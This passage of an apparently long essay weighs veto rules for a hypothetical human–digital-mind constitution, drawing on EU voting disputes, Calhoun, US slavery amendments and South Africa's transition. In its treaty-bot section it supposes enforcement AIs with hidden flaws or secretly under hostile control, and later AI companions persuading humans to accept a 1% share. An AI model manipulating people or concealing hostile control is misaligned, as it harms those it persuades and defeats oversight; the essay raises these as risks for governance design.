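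A majority can sometimes get around a veto by acting on a different legal basis. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU froze about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's money. The freeze depended on sanctions that all 27 governments had to renew every six months, so any one of them could have released the money by refusing. In December 2025 the Council, where the governments vote, kept the money frozen without these renewals by using an emergency economic clause. The clause requires only a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the measure, and Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called it unlawful. Its supporters argued that a sudden release would damage Europe's economy, which is the kind of harm the clause is meant to address. But if governments can call a foreign-policy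 measure an economic emergency whenever someone objects, the veto protects very little.

A workaround can also leave a veto in place. In the same month, EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion through enhanced cooperation, with Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic exempt from the costs. But backing the loan with the EU's budget required changing a budget rule, and that change needed unanimity, so Hungary could still veto it. Orbán blocked the loan amid a dispute over the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian oil to Hungary through Ukraine (LB.ua, 2026).

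### The argument in late 2026

Orbán, the most frequent objector, lost power after an election in April 2026, but the rule remained in place. In late August eleven governments, including France, Germany and Spain, wrote to Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief. The Government of the Netherlands' *Letter to Ms. Kaja Kallas* (2026) called the decision to lend the €90 billion "a significant milestone" and urged further change. Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to obstructive vetoes on foreign policy* (2026) lists the signatories' principles, including that states should abstain more often, avoid links to "substantially unrelated" matters, and give "substantiated vital reasons" if they block a move to majority voting.

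Little had changed by early December. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* noted that using the treaty clause to extend majority voting in foreign policy would require unanimity. After ministers discussed the matter, Kallas reported broad support for the current set-up and said members wanted to keep steering foreign policy, according to EEAS's *Informal meeting of Foreign Affairs Ministers (GYMNICH)*. She favoured looking more seriously at abstention. Reopening the treaties is no easier. SIEPS's *När spelreglerna skrivs om* reports that several states resist using the ordinary procedure, including Sweden, which signed the August letter.

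EU governments could drop some vetoes over membership talks without changing the treaties. In BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?*, Nikolaos Tzifakis notes that the treaties do not require unanimity at the intermediate stages of those talks. The governments added that requirement in the negotiating rules for each candidate. Officials in a human–digital society could similarly start asking for both human and digital consent at every preparatory step, so the settlement should limit the requirement to the final vote.

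Small states have the best reason to defend unanimity. Malta has about 0.1% of the EU's population. Under qualified-majority voting, it can block a decision only as part of a group of thirteen states, or of at least four states that together have more than 35% of the population. It may struggle to find allies against a decision that harms only Malta. Jan Muś argues in EUalive's *CFSP* that the EU has integrated its members politically without removing the differences that shape their foreign policies, so abolishing the veto would leave the underlying conflict in place.

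The opposing case is that small states also suffer when the EU cannot act, and that they have less power than large ones to act alone. Luxembourg, the second-smallest member, signed the August letter. A Verfassungsblog article goes further, arguing that the usual justifications for unanimity do not outweigh its disadvantages. Germany and others have promoted a compromise that PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Taming national interests within the CFSP* calls a "sovereignty safety net". It would introduce majority voting but let a state block decisions that affected its national interests.

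The small states' argument is stronger for humans facing a digital majority than for Malta. If Malta loses one EU vote, it can join a different coalition for the next. Humans who lost a pooled vote would have no third group to ally with, so they would need to find digital minds willing to vote against their own side.

### When there are only two parties

Separate treaties and enhanced cooperation cannot get around a refusal when there are only two constituencies. Nine US states could form a union without Rhode Island, and 25 EU states could sign the Fiscal Compact without Britain, because the willing states could still make an agreement among themselves. If humans refuse an amendment, only the digital constituency is left, and a rule it makes for itself cannot change what it owes to humans. Abstention does not get around a refusal either, because a side that agrees to step aside from a shared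 decision has in effect consented to it.

Either side could still get around the other's refusal by changing the legal basis and relabeling a shared matter as its own, much as the EU reclassified the freeze on Russian money. The panel that classifies amendments therefore matters even more when there are only two sides.

Dual consent has only two veto-holders, so it offers fewer opportunities to hold out than the union of thirteen American states or the EU did. If each party to an agreement had an independent 95% chance of approving a sensible amendment, all thirteen states would approve it about 51% of the time, all 27 EU members about 25%, and both constituencies about 90%. But a refusal is much harder to get round under dual consent.

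Willing individuals can also act without an amendment. If 3 billion humans thought the human share was too large, each could give a fifth of their part to digital minds. The human share would fall from 10% to 9.25%, and nobody who objected would lose anything. This works for property but not for deletion reviews, where one rule has to cover everyone.

### Choosing a fallback

For everything else, the settlement must specify what applies when one side refuses. The main options are to keep the status quo, send the dispute to a mediator, let an arbitrator impose an answer, or let the two sides follow separate rules. The choice affects negotiations before anyone refuses, because each side compares every offer with what it would get without a deal.

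Bostrom and Shulman expect the overwhelming majority of future resources to be in space, and think existing property arrangements offer no stable framework for sharing them. Suppose the settlement does not cover energy collected in space, and an amendment must divide the 100 units a year that a joint project would produce. In the simplest version of John Nash's 1950 bargaining theory, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. The figures below are invented.

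| Fallback | Humans without a deal | Digital minds without a deal | Predicted deal (humans / digital minds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo: nobody may use the energy | 0 | 0 | 50 / 50 |
| Mediation, then the status quo | 0 | 0 | 50 / 50 |
| Arbitration: likely award of 30 / 70, less 5 each for delay | 25 | 65 | 30 / 70 |
| Separate regimes: each side builds its own project | 10 | 60 | 25 / 75 |

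Under separate regimes, for instance, the two sides produce 70 units apart and 100 together, and they split the extra 30 equally. Humans get the 10 units they would produce alone plus 15, for a total of 25. The project is the same in every row, but the human share ranges from a quarter to a half.

**The status quo** gives an equal split here only because neither side has the energy yet. When an amendment would take something from one side, the status quo favours the side that already has it. It also favours the side that can wait longer. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, two sides take turns making offers, and each values a later deal less than an earlier one. If the offers come quickly, each side's share is roughly the other side's rate of impatience divided by the sum of the two rates. Digital minds who thought a thousand times faster than humans, and were a thousand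 times more impatient per calendar year, would get about 0.1% of the gain. They might avoid this by pausing themselves until humans had voted, so thinking speed alone does not determine which side has the stronger bargaining position.

**Mediation** leaves the payoffs unchanged, because either side can still say no. It helps when the sides have misunderstood each other or missed a deal that both would like. This is partly what happened between the two Irish votes, when governments learned which fears they could answer without changing the treaty. Since mediation costs little and leaves both vetoes in place, a settlement could require it after every refusal. A deadline would stop either side from using the talks to delay.

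**Arbitration** guarantees a final answer, but it lets an outsider change the settlement without one side's consent. It can also discourage compromise, because each side gains by exaggerating if the arbitrator tends to split the difference. Humans might demand 60 units and digital minds offer them nothing, each hoping to move the midpoint. In *final-offer arbitration*, which American baseball uses for players' salaries, the arbitrator must choose one side's offer unchanged. An arbitrator who thought 30 fair would choose the digital minds' offer of 20 over a human demand for 60. This gives both sides a reason to be moderate, but the loser must accept the other side's terms in full.

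Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI could help with the factual part of such disputes, for example by estimating how much energy a project would produce. They argue that people who each believe they are right have reason to support a neutral method before they know its conclusions. The sides should therefore agree on the arbitrator's methods when they write the settlement, before either can tell which later disputes those methods will help it win.

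**Separate regimes** go further than the opt-outs in Canada's constitution, because each side would run its own affairs and share as little as possible. This fallback would strengthen the bargaining position of whichever side would manage better alone, probably humans while they control the chip factories and power stations. If digital minds later built their own, they could threaten to leave every time humans refused an amendment. Separation would also be hard to carry out, because millions of digital minds might be running on human-owned computers and some humans might depend on digital doctors.

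Madison faced a similar problem when he asked what the ratifying states would owe those that refused. He answered that the two groups would have no political relation but that "the moral relations will remain uncancelled", and he hoped nobody would need to work out the details. A drafter should work them out in advance. At a minimum, neither side should be allowed to kill or delete members of the other or take their property, and each side should have time to move before anyone cuts off its power supply.

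The best fallback depends on the subject. Keeping the status quo is safest for basic protections, because arbitration could remove them against the will of the minds they protect. Arbitration is better for new resources and expired temporary clauses, where keeping the status quo would mean waste or a gap in the law. Separate regimes should require both sides' agreement. If either side could start a separation alone, the stronger side could override the other's veto by threatening to leave.

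### Enforcement by treaty bots

All these fallbacks assume that both sides obey the rule. Bostrom and Shulman's "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce agreements, might make disobedience impossible or at least very difficult. For example, a bot that held one of the keys to every data centre could block any deletion order that had not been reviewed. Bostrom and Shulman think that many such jobs would need an AI with at least human-level general ability, because the terms of an agreement often require judgement.

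Reliable enforcement could make whichever side was weaker much more secure, because it would no longer have to rely on the stronger side's goodwill. It would also allow bargains that would otherwise be too risky. For example, humans could accept a smaller share of resources today in return for shorter deletion reviews in five years, because the bot would prevent digital minds from keeping the first change and cancelling the second.

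But human deadlocks have often ended because somebody broke or bent the rule. If a treaty bot had enforced the Articles of Confederation, it would have stopped nine states from setting up a new government over Rhode Island's objection. Most Americans now admire that change. The new government also applied the pressure that finally moved Rhode Island, so without it the deadlock might have lasted much longer. In Cyprus, a treaty bot would have stopped Greek Cypriot members from amending the constitution without the Turkish Cypriot minority and taking away its veto. Bostrom and Shulman make the general point that copied minds could enforce minority rights or tyrannical rule equally well.

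Bostrom and Shulman are less sure that AI can help parties reach a bargain than that it can make them keep one. They think it might discourage threats and brinkmanship by making commitments credible. But this ability could make things worse if each side used it alone. If humans built a machine that rejected any offer below 60 units of energy, and digital minds built one that also demanded at least 60 for their side, no division of 100 units could satisfy both. The settlement should forbid such private commitments in negotiations over amendments. Calhoun expected the fear of anarchy to force compromise, but a bot that kept the old terms running smoothly would remove that fear.

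A drafter could leave some means of escape, though each has a cost:

- Both constituencies could switch the bot off by a joint vote. This corrects shared mistakes but does nothing for a side trapped by the other's refusal.
- The bot's mandate could expire every ten years unless both sides renewed it. Either side could then end enforcement by voting no, and the stronger side would have the most to gain from doing so.
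- An emergency body could suspend the bot, but whoever controlled that body could get round the veto.

A narrow mandate seems better than any of these alone. The bot could prevent a few serious and easily identified acts, such as unlawful deletion or the seizure of the human share, and leave the rest of the settlement to courts and politics. A joint vote could still switch it off. People would keep some room to improvise, but they would have less protection against slower abuses.

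Both sides would also have to be able to trust the bot. Building it together works only if each side can find flaws that the other might hide. Bostrom and Shulman propose an alternative for unequal parties, in which the less capable side designs the bot and the more capable side inspects it. If humans designed the bot, they would have less reason to fear a hidden feature. But they might be unable to design one strong enough to restrain minds much more capable than their own. Even a good design could become obsolete as digital minds improved, and every update would give someone another chance to insert a flaw.

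Using two bots, one built by each side, would not remove the problem. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of being secretly under hostile control. If either can use force alone, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one could misuse it. If both must agree, the chance that both are under hostile control is only 0.25%, but there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one will block legitimate enforcement. Requiring agreement is probably safer for the use of force. Either bot should be able to stop a deletion alone, because a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a wrongful deletion.

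A bot capable enough to enforce the treaty might be a digital mind with interests. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. If its makers had permanently committed it to one treaty, they would have engineered its consent. Such a mind should not vote on amendments to the treaty, but it would still need the guardians and protections that the settlement gives other non-voting minds. If possible, the two sides should build an enforcer with no interests, though they may not be able to tell whether they have succeeded.

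## Testing whether the veto protects an injustice

A treaty bot would hold both sides to unfair terms as firmly as to fair ones, and a veto can likewise keep unfair terms in place. The worst example is American slavery, which Calhoun meant his theory of separate consent to protect.

### What Calhoun's veto was for

In *Slavery a Positive Good*, an 1837 speech to the Senate, Calhoun argued that slavery benefited both races. He said that one part of every wealthy society had always lived on the labour of another, and that slavery spared the South the conflict between labour and capital. He urged senators not even to receive petitions against slavery, because he thought each concession would lead to another until the abolitionists won.

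By 1850 Calhoun wanted a constitutional amendment to restore the South's power to protect itself. He asked for one in his last major speech, now known as *The Clay Compromise Measures*, which another senator read for him because he was too ill. He warned that the South would soon have to choose between abolition and secession.

The plan for two presidents in Calhoun's *Discourse* would have protected slavery, because a southern president could have blocked every federal law that restricted it. Calhoun introduced the plan soon after complaining that abolitionists wanted to destroy "the existing relations between the races" and that their allies wanted to keep slavery out of new territories. The editor's introduction to an abridged version, Calhoun's *Discourse On The Constitution and Government*, explains that in practice his theory gave southern states a veto over any attempt to regulate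 or end slavery.

The South could already block an abolition amendment. Calhoun expected 20 northern and 14 southern states by the end of the 1850s, with Delaware neutral, and any nine of the 35 could have blocked an amendment. The new veto would have extended this protection to ordinary laws.

None of Calhoun's plans gave enslaved people a veto. In his *Speech on the Oregon Bill* (1848), he rejected the idea that everyone is born free and equal, called liberty a reward for mental and moral development, and described Black people as "utterly unqualified to possess liberty". The *Disquisition on Government* contains the same argument in general terms, so it was part of his theory as well as his politics. Slaveholders judged whether the people they enslaved had developed enough for liberty, and in 1834 South Carolina had made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read.

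In the 1850 census, about 385,000 of South Carolina's 669,000 people were enslaved. When Calhoun wrote of the state's consent, he meant the consent of a minority of its inhabitants. Under the US constitution, three-fifths of enslaved people also counted toward a state's House seats, so slave states gained power from people who could not vote. A human–digital settlement would repeat this if it gave companies extra votes for the digital minds they owned.

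The comparison between slavery and digital minds is limited because nobody could honestly doubt that enslaved people had interests, whereas some AI systems may have none. But the humans judging whether AI systems have interests would profit from deciding that they don't, as slaveholders profited from denying the interests of enslaved people.

### Whether to blame the principle or the list

Ross Lence, who edited Calhoun's collected writings, complained that Calhoun's defence of slavery had distracted scholars from his ideas. Liberty Matters' *John C. Calhoun and the Merits of Minority Rights* (2021) separates the two more carefully, arguing that his account of how a lasting majority exploits a lasting minority can help explain societies without slavery that are divided by religion or language. It also asks why slaveholders counted as a minority that needed protection and enslaved people did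 not.

On this view, Calhoun's principle was reasonable, but his list of the groups that should hold a veto was corrupt. The 3.2 million people enslaved in 1850 were the country's clearest example of a group that would always lose, so by his own reasoning they needed a veto more than anyone. With a veto, they could have blocked that year's Fugitive Slave Act, which made officials in free states help return people who had escaped.

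A reply in the same forum, *Slaveholder First, Republican Second* (2021), doubts that the theory and slavery can be separated. It points out that the South could protect its ordinary interests without a veto. Calhoun himself negotiated lower tariffs in the early 1830s, and southern politicians later kept them low by allying with the West. Slavery was different because slaveholders were a small group and opposition to slavery was growing in the North. This suggests the general objection that a veto is most useful to a group defending something it cannot justify to anyone else, because a group with an ordinary grievance can usually find allies.

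I think this objection is half right. Some groups with just claims also lack allies, and enslaved Americans had too few for generations, so a group's isolation doesn't show that its cause is bad. But isolated groups will value a veto most, and a drafter should be suspicious when one side demands a veto over a subject on which it has lost the argument.

There is a further problem that a better list would not have solved. Suppose enslaved people and slaveholders had both received vetoes in 1850.

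| Who has a veto | A harsher law on escapees | Abolition |
|---|---|---|
| Slaveholders only | Can pass | Slaveholders block it |
| Slaveholders and enslaved people | Enslaved people block it | Slaveholders block it |

The second veto would have stopped slavery from getting worse but freed nobody, because slavery was the status quo. The same veto would have been far more useful in 1787, when enslaved people could have refused the whole constitution until it freed them. The principle is therefore defensible only if the people it binds had a say in the terms the veto preserves. Calhoun's theory has no such requirement and gives each existing interest the power to stop change.

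### Slavery in the amendment rule

The framers of the US constitution protected the slave trade in the amendment rule. In August 1787 John Rutledge of South Carolina told the Philadelphia convention that the Carolinas and Georgia would never join unless they could keep importing slaves. Roger Sherman of Connecticut thought it better to allow this than to lose the three states, according to Minnesota State's *Debates on Slavery (1787)*.

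On 10 September the convention agreed that three-quarters of the states could amend the constitution. Madison, in *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, records that Rutledge objected, saying he would never let states with no stake in slavery and a prejudice against it alter the articles on slavery. The delegates met his objection by forbidding any such amendment before 1808. Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* explains that the final text shielded two clauses. One stopped Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808, and the other required Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population.

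This was stricter than a veto, because even a unanimous country could not have changed those clauses before the restriction expired in 1808. Congress voted in March 1807 to ban the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The ban did not apply to slavery inside the country, and the enslaved population grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

The proposed Corwin Amendment of 1861 had no expiry date. Ohio congressman Thomas Corwin wrote it to keep southern states from seceding. It would have barred any future amendment that let Congress abolish or interfere with slavery in a state. DocsTeach describes it as an attempt to make itself unamendable too, although its text did not expressly forbid its own repeal. Both houses approved it by the required two-thirds majority. Ohio Civil War Central's *Corwin Amendment* reports that Abraham Lincoln then said in his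 inaugural address that he had "no objection" to making the protection "express and irrevocable".

The Corwin Amendment fell far short of the 26 states it needed, though sources disagree about which states ratified it. The Gettysburg Compiler's *The Corwin Amendment* (2017) lists Kentucky, Ohio, Rhode Island, Maryland, Illinois and what became West Virginia. Ohio Civil War Central counts only Ohio and Maryland, and treats Illinois's vote as invalid because a convention cast it instead of the legislature.

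Calhoun had expected a secure veto to hold the country together. Seven states had already seceded when Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, and the offer did not bring them back. It came too late to test his prediction fairly, but its failure is not encouraging.

Four years later, Congress approved an amendment with the opposite purpose. The table combines figures from the National Archives' *Unratified Amendments*, the National Constitution Center's *13th Amendment*, and HistoryCentral's *13th Amendment Passed*.

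| Vote in Congress | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corwin Amendment, House, February 1861 | 133 | 65 | 67.2% |
| Corwin Amendment, Senate, March 1861 | 24 | 12 | 66.7% |
| Thirteenth Amendment, Senate, April 1864 | 38 | 6 | 86.4% |
| Thirteenth Amendment, House, June 1864 (failed) | 93 | 65 | 58.9% |
| Thirteenth Amendment, House, January 1865 | 119 | 56 | 68.0% |

The final House vote cleared two-thirds by only two votes, even though the Confederate states had no members there. Klein reports that Lincoln's administration had offered government jobs to defeated Democrats.

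Georgia became the 27th of 36 states to ratify the Thirteenth Amendment on 6 December 1865, completing the necessary three-quarters. Eight of the 27 were former Confederate states. Their new governments had formed under Union occupation or under President Andrew Johnson, who pressed them to ratify. Almost all voters in these eight states were white, so the people the amendment freed had practically no vote on it. Without the eleven seceding states, the count is 19 ratifications out of 25, which is still just over three-quarters.

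The amendment was therefore lawful in form, but the southern states did not consent freely. In peacetime, the fifteen slave states could have blocked abolition for as long as they voted together. Outvoting them would have taken 45 free states in a union of 60, and the United States has only 50 states today. Abolitionists had no realistic way to win under the amendment rule without a war, and the Civil War killed at least 620,000 soldiers.

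### South Africa's temporary power-sharing

White South Africans gave up a much stronger position with far less bloodshed. The National Party had ruled since 1948 under apartheid, a system of racial separation that denied the Black majority a national vote. White people were about an eighth of the population. In 1983 the party introduced a parliament with separate chambers for white, Coloured (mixed-race) and Indian members, and divided each group's "own affairs" from "general affairs". The white chamber could prevail in a deadlock and the Black majority had no chamber, so the arrangement resembled separate consent only slightly, and only on paper.

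In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalised the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and released its leader, Nelson Mandela. De Klerk accepted that everyone would vote, but he wanted lasting protection against majority rule. In September 1991 his National Party proposed replacing the president with a committee of the leaders of the largest parties, who would decide by consensus. An upper house would divide each region's seats equally among the parties with enough support there, whether they had won 60% of the vote or 15%. The plan mentioned parties instead of races, but in practice the National Party could have blocked the ANC indefinitely.

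Formal talks opened in December 1991 and broke down the following May over how an elected assembly would adopt the final constitution. The government wanted 75% majorities for the most important parts, including the powers of regions. It also wanted an upper house that could reject the text. The ANC offered 70% for most of the text and 75% for the bill of rights, with a referendum to break any deadlock that lasted six months.

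The gap of five percentage points mattered because of how many seats each party won in 1994. The 490-member assembly had 99 National Party members and 48 from Inkatha, a mainly Zulu party.

| Threshold | Votes needed to adopt | Votes needed to block | Could these two parties block with 147? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 327 | 164 | No |
| 70% | 343 | 148 | No, by one vote |
| 75% | 368 | 123 | Yes |

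Negotiators in 1992 could not have known these numbers, but both sides understood that the National Party and its allies might win around a quarter of the seats.

The talks recovered partly because Joe Slovo, a leading communist and ANC negotiator, proposed a "sunset clause" in 1992. It would let the ANC's opponents share power for a fixed number of years and let civil servants keep their jobs, but give no minority a permanent veto. The interim constitution of 1993 followed this approach. Any party with at least 5% of the seats in the National Assembly could join the cabinet until 1999, and a party with 20% could name a deputy president. De Klerk had wanted important cabinet decisions to require a special majority. He gave this up shortly before the deal, which left his party with the right to cabinet seats but no power to block decisions.

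All South African adults could vote in April 1994. The National Party won 82 of the 400 seats, just enough for de Klerk to become a deputy president. The new assembly needed a two-thirds majority to adopt the final constitution, and if it failed, 60% of voters could approve a text in a referendum. The constitution also had to follow 34 principles that the negotiators had agreed beforehand. The Constitutional Court rejected the assembly's first text in September 1996 for breaching some of them and approved a revised one in December. By then the National Party had left the government, although it could have stayed for another three years.

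This precedent is more hopeful than the American one, but it wasn't a complete success. The settlement protected property as well as political rights, and apartheid had given white people most of the land. That unfair distribution outlasted both the veto dispute and the party that had created it. A government audit found in 2017 that white owners still held 72% of the farmland owned by individuals. An amendment to allow expropriation without compensation won 204 votes to 145 in December 2021, short of the 267 it needed. Some opponents thought it went too far and others thought it did too little, so white resistance alone doesn't explain the failure.

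### Unfair starts in both directions

Humans will probably write the first human–digital settlement before any digital minds can vote on it. Suppose they give themselves 60% of resources and let owners delete digital minds at will. Years later, 72 billion digital minds receive the vote and an equal veto. By then, the average human has 13.5 times as much as the average digital mind. Digital minds can block worse terms, but they can't improve the existing ones unless more than 4 billion of the 8 billion humans agree. A veto given to enslaved people in 1850 would similarly have let them block harsher laws but not end slavery on their own.

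The veto could also protect an injustice that benefits digital minds. Suppose the human share starts at 10% and is cut to 1% after AI companions persuade most humans that 1% will be enough. Humans later discover that it isn't. The average digital mind now has eleven times as much as the average human, and the 36 billion digital minds can veto giving anything back. Humans still have their own veto, but it only protects their remaining 1%.

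In either case, the winners might sincerely believe they deserve what they have. Liberty Matters observes that Calhoun's theory gave slaveholders "a good conscience". Humans might say that they built the hardware, and digital minds might say that they get far more well-being from each unit of resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider settling such claims by each side's bargaining power, but warn that this comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'". This approach also gives no guidance to people who want to help those with no power to bargain.

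A drafter needs a way to tell an unjust term from one that a side merely dislikes. Asking who agreed to the term is a start, but humans and digital minds could both have agreed under pressure, and a term that nobody agreed to may still be fair. It also helps to ask who is worse off if the term stays, and whether they could have refused it.

Shulman and Bostrom's test is also useful here. It asks whether people would accept the same measure among humans in the same position. They pair it with two principles of non-discrimination. If two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, their moral status should not depend on whether they run on a computer or on whether they were manufactured or born. Humans would not accept a rule that let a company kill any person it had paid to create, but they might well accept a limit on how many children someone could have if she could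 produce one every few minutes.

This test works best for emulated humans. It is less helpful for a mind with no human equivalent, because it relies on comparison with a human case. It also cannot determine whether 10% is a fair share, but it can identify some of the worst terms, which a veto should not protect.

### Voting before any veto begins

The most direct remedy is to give the excluded side a vote on the founding terms before either side's veto begins. South Africa did something similar when it let everyone elect the assembly that wrote the final constitution. Humans and digital minds would begin with a temporary settlement. Neither side could use a veto to preserve it, and both would have to approve the permanent terms in separate votes.

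It is hard to decide what should happen if humans and digital minds don't agree. If the human-written terms continue, humans lose nothing when digital minds vote no. If the terms lapse into a pooled vote, a digital majority can vote no and then take whatever it wants. The drafter needs a default that neither side would choose. For example, both sides could keep what they need to live, deletions could stop except in emergencies, and a trustee could hold the disputed resources until the two sides reached a deal.

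Even then, the terms might favour the side that could wait longer. Humans could also shape the result by deciding which digital minds to build before the vote, so the tests for engineered consent matter most at this stage. Digital minds able to vote may not exist for many years. Humans cannot reasonably leave all property in trust until then, so the trust should cover only new resources, such as energy from space. The first settlement should also set a date or an event that starts the founding vote.

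Later arrivals will not have agreed to the constitution either. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every constitution should expire after about 19 years, so that one generation could not bind the next. Madison replied that regular expiry would cause dangerous gaps in government, and that people who live under a constitution without objecting tacitly accept it. His second argument is weak for a digital mind that someone can delete for objecting. One review after a fixed period, with the old basic protections in force throughout, would partly address Jefferson's concern without creating the gaps Madison feared.

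### Protections that no vote can remove

Some protections could begin before anyone votes and stay in force whatever the voters decide. Since 1949, for example, Germany's constitution has barred any amendment that affects its basic commitment to human dignity, even if every member of parliament supports it.

But the Corwin Amendment would also have been a protection that later amendments could not remove. Unlike the German rule, it would have protected one group's power over another. The German rule protects everyone, and one person's dignity does not require anyone else to lose theirs. A drafter could therefore reserve permanent status for protections that every member of the society can hold at the same time. "Nobody may own another mind" meets this standard, while "Humans keep 60% of resources" does not.

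This standard would rightly rule out a permanent guarantee of all existing property. A right that sounds neutral can protect an injustice if the law lets people own what they should not. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens. It also ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories, partly because a ban would deprive slaveholders of their property.

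Permanent protections may also take more resources than their drafters expect. Suppose every digital mind has a permanent right to enough computing power to run slowly, and providing this to 72 billion minds takes 30% of all resources. If the digital population doubled twice, it would take 120%. The right would have to come with a limit on copying, or apply only to minds that somebody had lawfully created and provided for.

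### Letting a court override the veto

A court could correct an unfair term that one side refuses to change, though this would be unusual. Courts in several countries can strike down an amendment, but here judges would have to change the constitution themselves because no amendment had passed.

South Africa's Constitutional Court is a useful model because its power had clear limits. It compared the new constitution with principles that the main parties had already accepted, and sent the text back to the elected assembly instead of rewriting it. A court for humans and digital minds could suspend a clause that breached a basic protection, give both sides a year to replace it, and impose a temporary rule only if they failed.

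The court could itself be a product of the unfair founding. In *Dred Scott*, for example, five of the nine judges came from slave states. If humans set up the court before digital minds can vote, human judges will decide whether the humans who appointed them were unjust. Digital minds should therefore help to choose the judges before the court rules on the founding terms. Even then, a power to override one side's consent can outlast the emergency that justified it, as it did in Cyprus after judges relied on the doctrine of necessity.

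A court also cannot settle most disputes about distribution. Judges can recognise that deletion without review breaches a right to life, but no legal principle determines whether humans should have 10% or 8% of all resources.

### Making protections easier to strengthen than to weaken

A gentler remedy is a one-way rule that sets a lower threshold for strengthening a protection than for weakening it. Digital minds could then strengthen the deletion clause with the support of, say, a third of humans, while weakening it would still need majorities of both groups. In *Katzenbach v. Morgan* (1966), Justice William Brennan similarly wrote that Congress could add to the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection but not dilute it. The Supreme Court narrowed this power in 1997.

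The US constitution also contains an asymmetric veto, which belongs only to the party that would lose. The amendment rule says that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate "without its Consent", in the text on the Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's site. The Heritage Foundation notes that this protection is permanent, but a state may waive it. The clause also shows the weakness of this kind of veto, because giving one state a larger share of the Senate's votes always leaves the others with a smaller one.

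The same problem arises in the example settlement, where humans have 10% of resources. Digital minds propose to ban permanent deletion and to store every suspended mind, running each one occasionally so that it doesn't lose all contact with the world. This would take 3% of all resources. Digital minds say that the amendment strengthens the deletion clause. If the 3% comes out of the human share, humans can reply that it weakens their guarantee. Both descriptions are accurate, so a one-way rule that relied on labels would let whoever wrote the amendment choose the threshold. Humans could exploit it too, by calling a rise in their own share from 10% to 13% a stronger right to subsistence.

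The answer depends on who pays.

| Who pays the 3% | Human share afterwards | Digital share afterwards | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 7% | 90% | Majorities on both sides |
| Digital minds | 10% | 87% | Digital majority, with a third of humans |
| Both, in proportion to their shares | 9.7% | 87.3% | Digital majority, with a third of humans, up to a fixed limit |

If digital minds pay, the amendment takes no resources from humans, and the lower threshold is easy to defend. Some human support is still necessary because the stored files could be dangerous if stolen. Sharing the cost proportionally is reasonable for a protection that prevents serious harm, since each side gives up 3% of what it has. But digital minds could use the lower threshold repeatedly. Ten such amendments would cut the human share from 10% to about 7.4%, even if two-thirds of humans opposed every one. Limiting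 the total loss to, for example, half a percentage point in ten years would prevent this. Humans should have the same right to strengthen their own basic protections, with the same limit on what they take from digital minds.

The one-way rule is weakest where the founding terms were most unfair. If humans began with 95% of resources, digital minds might be unable to pay for their own protection, and the rule would stop them from taking the money from humans. Britain faced a similar question when it abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833. Parliament paid the slaveholders £20 million and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. Most of those people had to keep working for their former owners, largely without pay, until 1838. In the United States, the Thirteenth Amendment freed people without compensating their owners, but only after the owners had lost a war. A one-way rule can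 add protections to a roughly fair settlement, but it can't take back a large unfair share without the holder's consent, so the founding vote has to correct that share before the holder has a veto.
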